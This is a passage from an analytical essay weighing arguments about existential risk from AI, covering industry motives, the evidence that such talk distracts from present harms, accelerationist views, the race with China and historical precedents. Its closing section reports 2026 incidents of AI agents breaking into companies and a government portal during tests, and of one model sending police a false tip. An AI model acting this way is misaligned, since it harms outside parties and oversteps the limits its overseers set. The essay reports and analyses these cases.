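The evidence about policy is more damaging. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A month later, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act and had told them that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Together these positions suited OpenAI, because it could help write the rules for future systems while avoiding some of the rules for the systems it was selling. A company could still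 hold both sincerely, since a law can be badly drafted. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei were briefing the UN Security Council, which would have had little reason to invite them if AI were seen as ordinary office software.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that powerful companies promote the idea of human-level AI to raise their own value, and that a company which warns about AI escaping control while building it is certain to get attention. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found only one that explicitly examined the strategic interests of the big technology companies. It is therefore fair to criticize academics who write about this danger for seldom asking who benefits from the topic. But the review doesn't show whether the companies do benefit, because it didn't measure the effect on any company's value.

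Swoboda and colleagues doubt that alarm attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, and public alarm grew over the same period, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. They add that executives in other industries, including tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates while playing down the dangers of their products. Rich companies get meetings with ministers without raising alarm. This is right, but alarm may still affect what ministers ask about in those meetings.

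Their paper treats self-interest only as a set of premises in the distraction claim, not as a separate argument, so they never ask whether companies profit from alarm in ways that don't distract anyone. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The test that critics apply to executives presumably applies to him as well.

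### Evidence that some of them mean it

Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry, which is familiar with catastrophic risk, always minimised it. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is, but it could equally be a sign that their warnings aren't a strategy. If frightening the public were good for business, it is odd that no earlier industry with a dangerous product discovered this. One explanation for the difference is that some AI executives believe their own warnings.

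Some leaders of AI companies made this claim before they had any AI products to sell. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The belief may still have helped him later, since OpenAI recruited staff and donors by promising to develop AI safely.

AI companies have also disagreed with one another. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2023 that speculative and somewhat futuristic predictions should not crowd out present problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on extinction. Both men had products to sell when they made the distraction claim. A company that gives its models away, as Meta then did, has reason to fear rules based on catastrophic risk, so self-interest can lead companies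 to play down the danger as easily as to exaggerate it.

Alarm about advanced AI led to a Californian bill that the biggest AI companies opposed, which is more informative than their executives' statements. Bareis and colleagues cite the bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, as an example of alarm steering lawmakers towards speculative threats. It would have required safety tests for the most capable models and made companies legally liable for certain catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought it could burden California's AI companies.

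A critic can reply that general warnings are free and liability is expensive, so a selfish company would issue the warnings and oppose the bill. That is true, and it is probably the most defensible form of the self-interest argument. But a worried company might do the same if it expected its competitors to carry on regardless. A better test is whether companies accept disadvantages they could avoid. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model for at least six weeks is some evidence of sincerity, though six weeks is not very long.

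Bareis and colleagues are less convincing about Washington. They say the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice-President Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. This is hard to reconcile with Vance's statement in a speech that he had not come to Paris to talk about AI safety, or with Andreessen's manifesto, which Oldenburg and Papyshev chose to represent people who want faster development and fewer rules.

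People inside the companies have also made sacrifices to warn about AI's dangers. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI did not see all talk of danger as good publicity, although it may have wanted to control who spoke about it. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to issue his warning, and Hinton left Google before issuing his.

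Professors such as Bengio do not sell chatbots, but people outside the companies who warn about AI have interests too. Some run organisations that depend on donors who fear extinction, and others have written bestsellers about it. The critics have similar interests, since Bender and Hanna have also published a book and DAIR depends on grants. Ignoring everyone who gains something from their opinion about AI would leave few people to consult.

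### An interested speaker can be right

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, and then learns that AI companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, because the warnings are profitable. She should give the warnings no weight and stay at 10 per cent. If the companies were twice as likely to warn when the danger was real, she should move up to about 18 per cent. The warnings would be a reason to go below 10 per cent only if companies were more likely to warn when there was no danger, which critics have not argued.

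Finding that someone has a motive to make a claim weakens their word as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If a roofer who would be paid for the repair says a roof is about to collapse, the sensible response is to have someone else inspect it.

A speaker's motives matter most when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent carries weight mainly because he works at Anthropic and has presumably seen things that outsiders haven't, so his position there is relevant. Motives hardly matter to Good's argument about machines designing machines, because anyone can examine its steps. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would help with claims like Hubinger's, provided that the companies don't choose what the evaluators may publish.

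### How alarm might distract

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. One of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the stories in Bostrom's book make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The *Nature* editorial, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, more bluntly described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

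The usual reasoning is that attention is finite, so focusing on extinction must draw it away from something else. Bareis and colleagues say that resources spent on one possible future are inevitably redirected from another future or from a present problem. But the attention need not come from other problems with AI. A person who spends an hour reading about superintelligence might otherwise have read about inflation, or might become interested in AI and go on to read about facial recognition.

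To find out where the claim is weak, Swoboda and colleagues set it out in steps. They begin with four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing that they should regulate themselves;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their legislation on AI systems that may exist one day.

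A further premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if all the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction is possible. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that a waste of effort.

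Parts of Swoboda and colleagues' case are now out of date. They found little evidence that companies consistently direct discussion towards future risks, and mentioned that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images made by its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That reading was reasonable at the time, but in the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies spent weeks discussing superintelligence in public, which makes the third effect on the list much easier to believe. Whether it distracts anyone from bias is still an open question, and Swoboda and colleagues were right to treat that question separately.

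### What happened when people read the headlines

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

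Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

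Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who had read about catastrophe should have rated immediate risks lower than people who had read nothing. The table gives the difference between those two groups in points on the scale.

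| Effect of reading about catastrophe | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the differences in bold are statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for running many tests. The correction matters because they preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough that a few will appear significant by chance.

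The headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. In Study 2, worry about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, as a critic would predict. This was the largest change in the table, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction.

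Study 3 was partly an attempt to replicate that result, but the result did not recur. The p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report implies that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. That range allows for a small distraction effect but not a large one. An effect on British readers remains possible, because half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American.

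People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm includes human extinction. Perhaps they took the top of the scale to mean "very bad" and didn't distinguish beyond that.

The paper's title is more definite than Hoes's statement, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The more cautious wording seems about right, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. A questionnaire also lets people rate every risk as very concerning, but a parliament with one afternoon for AI, or a foundation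 with one grant to award, has to prioritise.

### Laws, grants and summits

The evidence on institutions is weaker, since nobody can observe what they would have done without the 2023 statement on extinction. Governments did continue to address present harms. President Biden's order on AI, issued five months after the statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. The EU passed its AI Act after von der Leyen's speech about extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critical scholarship like Gebru's informed the act, and that it concentrates on present harms instead of speculative ones. In Britain, a House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of apocalypse distract them.

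Critics have better examples in international meetings and in how laws are carried out. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered all the risks to democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally takes up global dangers, as climate summits do, and leaves local ones to national governments. Bareis and colleagues note that the European Commission chose Bengio to chair one of the groups writing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. He may have been a good choice, but the appointment suggests that people concerned about catastrophe gained influence over how officials would apply a law designed mainly for other problems.

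Organisations that work on present harms did not lose their funding, at least in the first months. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million for two years, after giving it $1 million for three years in 2021. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million for three years, compared with $570,000 for five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work of this kind. Foundations can take a long time to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect what they thought before the alarm. The organisations might also have received more without the alarm.

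American politics since then provides a rough test. If fear of extinction had been crowding out concern about bias and fraud, that concern should have recovered when the fear lost influence in Washington in 2025. Instead, President Trump began his term by revoking Biden's order, including the parts about discrimination. This is weak evidence, because a change of government alters many things at once, but it suggests that both groups of campaigners were losing to people who wanted fewer rules of any kind, and that neither was gaining at the other's expense.

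### How much of the news is about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read. To find out what newspapers print, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024 (*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, 2025). They found 16,312 that described at least one harm or risk, and counted how many of these mentioned each type. An article could count towards more than one type.

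| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About one article in fourteen mentioned an existential risk. Nearly twice as many (13.0 per cent) mentioned discrimination and bias, and about a quarter mentioned economic risks. Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk more often than those on the left (9.1 per cent against 6.8 per cent). European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned it most, at 9.0 per cent, and African outlets least.

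These figures are approximate because OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the reading and sorting. When Allaham and colleagues compared its work with 1,060 examples they had labelled themselves, they found that it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. They therefore reported only the six of the twelve categories that it recognised reasonably well. The omitted categories included the concentration of power, one of the critics' main worries, so the study doesn't show how often newspapers covered it.

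*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It draws on the same news database over the same months as their other study, so the two are not independent. It gives no separate figure for existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also includes chatbots that are easy to trick into misbehaving. Right-leaning American outlets mostly used this category for loss of control and mass death, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable software. Even with all of this included, the category appeared in 20.0 per cent of American articles, about the same share as discrimination and toxic content (20.2 per cent) and much less than social, economic and environmental harm (37.3 per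 cent).

These findings make it hard to argue that extinction dominated news about AI in those years. Coverage of extinction could still have displaced other stories, because nobody knows what editors would have printed instead. Counting articles also gives a paragraph on page 20 as much weight as a front-page story. Both studies end almost two years before Coxon resigned in September 2026, so the proportions may be quite different now.

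### What makes people act

Even if people can worry about both kinds of harm, they may be more willing to act on one than the other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the message in each set that was most likely to make them act, and the one least likely to, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

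This method forces people to choose, unlike the scales that Hoes and Gilardi used. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and people more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's summary says that it came last in every demographic group, but this is an exaggeration, because the results put it fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

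Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on the risks of AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously, and the result did not favor the message one might expect them to prefer. But they recommend campaigning on everyday harms, so a test that supports that strategy is convenient for them.

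The test has other limits. Three messages can't cover everything one might say about extinction, and one weak message can lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did for mental health. People reported what they thought would move them, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, because they thought retraining was up to them. A ranking also doesn't show whether the message in last place moves nobody or just fewer people than the others. The fieldwork came before the break-ins of July 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

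Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to things they can relate to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Google searches fit their account fairly well. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023 from a very low base, and far more people searched for news about the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when one of those deaths was in the news.

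They want campaigners to start with AI's effects on jobs and children, then press for measures that would also help prevent a catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. People who fear extinction would then be spending money to draw attention to AI's present harms, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. They concede that the plan might not work, because a legislature could respond to a child's death by setting an age limit for chatbots and then do nothing more.

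## The view that alarm about AI is the greater danger

While Trippenbach and colleagues looked for the warnings most likely to make people act, Jensen Huang would rather people heard fewer of them. He runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, he also argued that pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. By September, he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 per cent and questioned the motives of AI leaders who wanted a slowdown, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

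In *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, Landymore quotes Huang as saying that the other side's case includes "a lot of very sensible things". But it bothers Huang that frightening messages lead to policy, which may affect his industry.

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, people who hold this view mostly agree that AI is momentous. They think fear of it will produce rules and delays that cause deaths, slow growth and let China take the lead. They add that people have often feared new technologies and have usually been wrong.

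The investor Marc Andreessen made all these arguments in 2023. In a June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the alarm a moral panic and named Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which followed in October, says "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented a form of murder.

Mark Zuckerberg gives a calmer version of this view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published on 10 August 2026. He is surprised that people who develop AI talk so much about doom, and he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He takes the risks seriously enough to discuss them one by one, including loss of control, but thinks the answer to risks from new science is to speed science up.

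### The same superlatives

In that essay, Zuckerberg calls superintelligence the most profound technological advance in people's lifetimes. In September, President Trump repeated a stronger claim to reporters, that the technology was "bigger than the industrial revolution, far bigger than the internet", but he credited it to others ("they're saying"), according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

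According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order's text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead, so that their language reflects the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates. In the newspaper's view, he wanted to improve AI's reputation. It cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

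MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines the new term as covering the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so a program that recommends films probably counts as super intelligence under the order. The order does not claim that machines now far surpass the best humans, so people who want to ban superintelligence and officials who want to promote "super intelligence" may now be talking about different things.

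The scale claim can support speed as easily as caution because it concerns how much is at stake, not whether delay or haste would be the worse mistake. If AI could cure most diseases, every month without it does serious harm. But a month spent on safety is a small loss if AI could kill everyone. Someone who believes AI could do either has to weigh the harm from delay against the risk from haste.

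### What a delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a rough estimate is that a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. If AI could prevent nearly every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

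On these numbers, anyone who takes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent seriously should support a short delay, provided it makes AI safer. Huang, who thinks the risk is zero, should oppose even a one-day delay. A long ban is harder to justify. On the first assumption, 50 years without advanced AI would lead to 300 million more deaths, and the ban would have to lower the risk by almost four percentage points to make up for them. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 per cent should reject it, at least if they count only people alive today. Bostrom counted future generations in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, and concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

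The harm from a delay also depends on what gets delayed. Zuckerberg's medical example is Biohub, the research organisation he started with his wife, which has released models of proteins and cells. Governments could let work like that continue while pausing the largest general-purpose models. Doctors could also keep using the models they already have. Andreessen is right that some delays would lead to deaths, but his claim that "any deceleration" would do so is too strong.

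Little evidence supports Huang's claim that alarm keeps investors away. Funding for generative AI soared in 2023, the year of the statement on extinction, and Landymore puts Nvidia's own value at nearly $5 trillion. Huang also said 90 per cent of the messaging was about the end of the world and pessimism. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in only about 7 per cent of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI, although the other articles could count as "pessimism" and the data end in 2024.

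### The race with China

Trump summarized the race argument at the White House on 29 September: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The White House's June executive order, *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026), had attributed America's lead partly to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

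Zuckerberg argues that even a two-month lead is very valuable because rivals copy innovations within months, and that a policy that slowed American releases by one month could put that lead at risk. He thinks falling behind would almost certainly be a larger national security problem than any specific problem that arises in developing AI.

The strength of this argument depends on what China would do if the United States slowed down. In a model of the race, two countries each value winning at +10 and losing at −10. If neither races, each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a country that races alone always wins. If either country races, there is some chance of a catastrophe, which subtracts 100 from each country's result. The table gives one country's average result.

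| Chance of catastrophe | This country's choice | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | −5 | +4.5 |
| 5% | Hold back | −14.5 | 0 |
| 20% | Race | −20 | −12 |
| 20% | Hold back | −28 | 0 |

Trump's remark leaves out the possibility that nobody wins. If the rival is going to race anyway, this country does better by racing too, even when the danger is high. If the rival would hold back, racing is still the better choice at a 5 per cent risk but not at 20 per cent, with the switch at about 9 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that people who disagree about the race may really disagree about how great the danger is, or about whether China can be trusted.

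There is a little evidence about China's intentions. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which promised the next exchange by November. The Chinese text, which appears beside it in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but says "AI" wherever the Americans wrote "SI". Asked about the new term, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

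On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a speech Bessent gave to an American audience.

This counts against the claim that China won't discuss the dangers, but it doesn't show that China would slow down, since neither government has promised to. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, says that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the warning channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies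 report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger. Rules like these would fall well short of a treaty on the pace of AI development, but a treaty would need some of the same rules, because neither country will hold back for long unless it can check on the other.

People who make the race argument disagree about how much time there is. The day after the summit, Trump said that the United States would not put on the brakes and claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right about the lead, there is room for a delay of some months. Zuckerberg concedes that taking longer over new risks may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead, and Meta itself has held back its Muse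 model for months.

They also disagree about chips. Zuckerberg wants to keep the export controls that slow foreign laboratories. Huang clashed with Amodei in 2025 over export restrictions that would have limited Nvidia's sales. Who gets the chips should presumably matter a great deal to anyone who thinks a month's lead could decide the future.

### Technopanics

A moral panic is a public reaction out of proportion to the danger that set it off. In 2008 the media scholar Alice Marwick used "technopanic" for a moral panic about a new medium, especially one that young people use. Such a panic leads to attempts to control young people or the companies that make the medium.

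Her example was MySpace, then the largest social network in America. Newspapers and a popular television programme warned that adults were using such sites to trick and abduct children. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted by 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networks for minors, but the Senate never passed it. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire later found that online predators accounted for about 1 per cent of arrests for sex crimes against minors that year. Their earlier study had found that only about 5 per cent of offenders who met their victims online pretended to be teenagers. The danger was real, but it was rarer than the coverage suggested and usually took a different form.

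Zuckerberg, whose own social network benefited from the bill's failure, generalises from cases like this. He writes that each transformative advance brought fear that people would be left behind, and that each time more people ended up sharing greater prosperity, health and freedom. A record like that is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the next warning, but it can't show that the warning is false. The MySpace example is also awkward for him because, although parents who feared strangers were mostly worried about the wrong thing, social media went on to cause other harms. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as their example of regulators acting too late.

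Some alarms were justified. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that adding lead to petrol would slowly poison the public. An executive of the company that sold the additive called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Americans burned leaded petrol for decades, and the ban on its use in road vehicles took effect only in 1996. Others look exaggerated in hindsight because people acted on them, as programmers did when they repaired old software before the year 2000.

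The record of past warnings is even less useful for judging the risk of extinction. Every earlier warning that humanity was about to die out was wrong, but nobody would have survived to record a correct one. The record also helps most if AI resembles earlier technologies, so Zuckerberg and Trump weaken their own reassurance when they say AI is far bigger than any of those technologies.

### Safety without slowing down

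Zuckerberg proposes a balance of power as the alternative to caution. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, saying that widely available AI would help defenders repair their systems. He also applies it to the danger of a takeover, saying that many AI systems serving different people would keep one another in check.

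This works best where attack and defence are about equally hard. It works less well for a new disease, since one person might release it while everyone else had to be vaccinated. Zuckerberg's answer is to control the physical materials, develop cures faster, and change the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That is a reasonable way to deal with small failures, but a bad one if the first failure kills millions.

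Zuckerberg also acknowledges that an AI able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. His remedy is to devote a large majority of computing power to goals that people choose. But at 100 times the efficiency, a system running on 1 per cent of the world's computing power would match all the rest, so a large majority wouldn't be enough. The balance would survive only if everyone else got the same improvements quickly, or if several such systems appeared at once. He mentions the second possibility but doubts that people could rely on those systems to be benevolent.

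Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Mark Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who has the power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. The timing did not help him, as the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

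The White House accord of 29 September tried to make AI safer without limiting how fast it is developed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that sign it agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. Zuckerberg had given Meta's independent directors a similar role in August.

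Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text allows that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Amodei signed it less than three weeks after asking the industry to slow down. Huang, whose estimate of 0 per cent Hong had reported eight days earlier, also signed. Signing didn't require Huang to change his mind, because the controls are meant to stop models from breaking into other people's computers, which models had already done.

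## Does AI have a precedent?

Nearly everyone in this debate argues from history. Zuckerberg points to technologies that people feared and then prospered from, Narayanan and Kapoor to electric motors, Kayser-Bril to tobacco, and many of those who fear extinction to the atomic bomb. Each comparison fits some features of AI and not others, so the novelty claim is easier to test as five smaller questions:

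1. Does the technology act on its own?
2. Does it help to improve itself?
3. How fast does it spread?
4. Who controls it?
5. Can people undo their mistakes with it?

| | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | The internet | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its own? | No | No | Rarely (computer worms) | Yes, once released | Yes, on tasks people set (disputed) |
| Helps to improve itself? | No | A little | Somewhat | No, though it can mutate | Yes, but how strongly is disputed |
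| Speed of spread | Nine countries in 80 years | Decades | About ten years to a billion users | Perhaps months | Years among individuals, slower in firms (disputed) |
| Who controls it? | Governments | Utilities, under regulation | Nobody as a whole | Laboratories, until release | A few companies, and anyone with a copy of an open model |
| Can people undo mistakes? | Not a detonation | Usually | Usually, except leaks | Hardly, once it spreads | Usually, so far (disputed) |

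The pathogen column is partly guesswork, because it relies on what natural epidemics have done.

Most rows in the table have precedents. Viruses act without instructions, the internet spread quickly, and private firms built much of the electricity supply. The second row comes closest to being unique to AI, but engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Only the combination is new, and any technology looks unique if enough of its features are compared. The combination matters if it stops a remedy that used to work from working. For example, a virus spreads by itself but doesn't look for ways around a quarantine, and a government can guard a stock of uranium more easily than a computer file.

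### The letter of 1939

On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped him draft. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) opens with the prospect that uranium could become "a new and important source of energy" and adds that a chain reaction made "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable. Einstein believed that Germany was supporting such research and urged the United States to do the same.

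Einstein's letter took more than two months to reach Roosevelt, and war broke out in Europe in the meantime. The economist Alexander Sachs presented it to him on 11 October, according to the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. By 19 October, Roosevelt had set up a committee to study uranium. The committee recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments (Library of Congress, 2020), and the Manhattan Project began in 1942.

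Historians differ on how much credit the letter deserves. The Nuclear Museum calls it vital, while OSTI calls Roosevelt's approval "merely the first decision among many". The dates support OSTI's view, since the government moved from research to development only in 1941, after British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible.

Szilard, like Hinton and Coxon, was an expert trying to make a slow government listen, but he and Einstein wanted the United States to move faster because Germany might build a bomb first. That is closer to Trump's argument about China than to Coxon's. The precedent is not encouraging for people who want a race. According to the Nuclear Museum, the German programme never came remotely close to a bomb, and by 1945 Szilard was drafting a petition because he feared what the Americans would do with theirs. Roosevelt could not have known this in 1939, and his decision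 was reasonable given what he did know. Governments now have no better view of a rival's laboratories unless they arrange one.

The likeness with AI fails in at least three places.

The first difference is ownership. Roosevelt's government paid for the bomb and could have stopped the project by withholding the money. Private companies started building frontier AI without seeking a president's approval, so a president who wants them to stop needs either the legal power to make them or their consent.

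AI also differs from the atomic bomb because it is sold to the public, so limits on it immediately deprive users of something useful. But commercial use doesn't rule out control. Uranium did become a source of energy, as hoped in the letter, and many countries wanted reactors while fearing one another's bombs. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency has promoted nuclear power and inspected reactors to check that nobody diverts the fuel to weapons. Gates has this agency in mind, and it suits a commercial technology better than the history of the bomb alone would suggest.

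The last difference is that anyone with a finished AI model can copy it like any other computer file, while making a second bomb takes more enriched uranium. This makes the theft or deliberate release of a model much more serious. But frontier models are still hard to build. Training one takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could look for data centres much as they look for enrichment plants, so a treaty could still slow the creation of new models.

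### What the agents did

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". About 700 agents took part over some two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Other disclosures followed, which Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) sets out:

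- Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. It found the cases by going back through more than 141,000 test runs.
- Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company.
- Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.
- Australia's prime minister said on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information.
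- Anthropic said on 9 October that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The tip was marked as spam and went no further.
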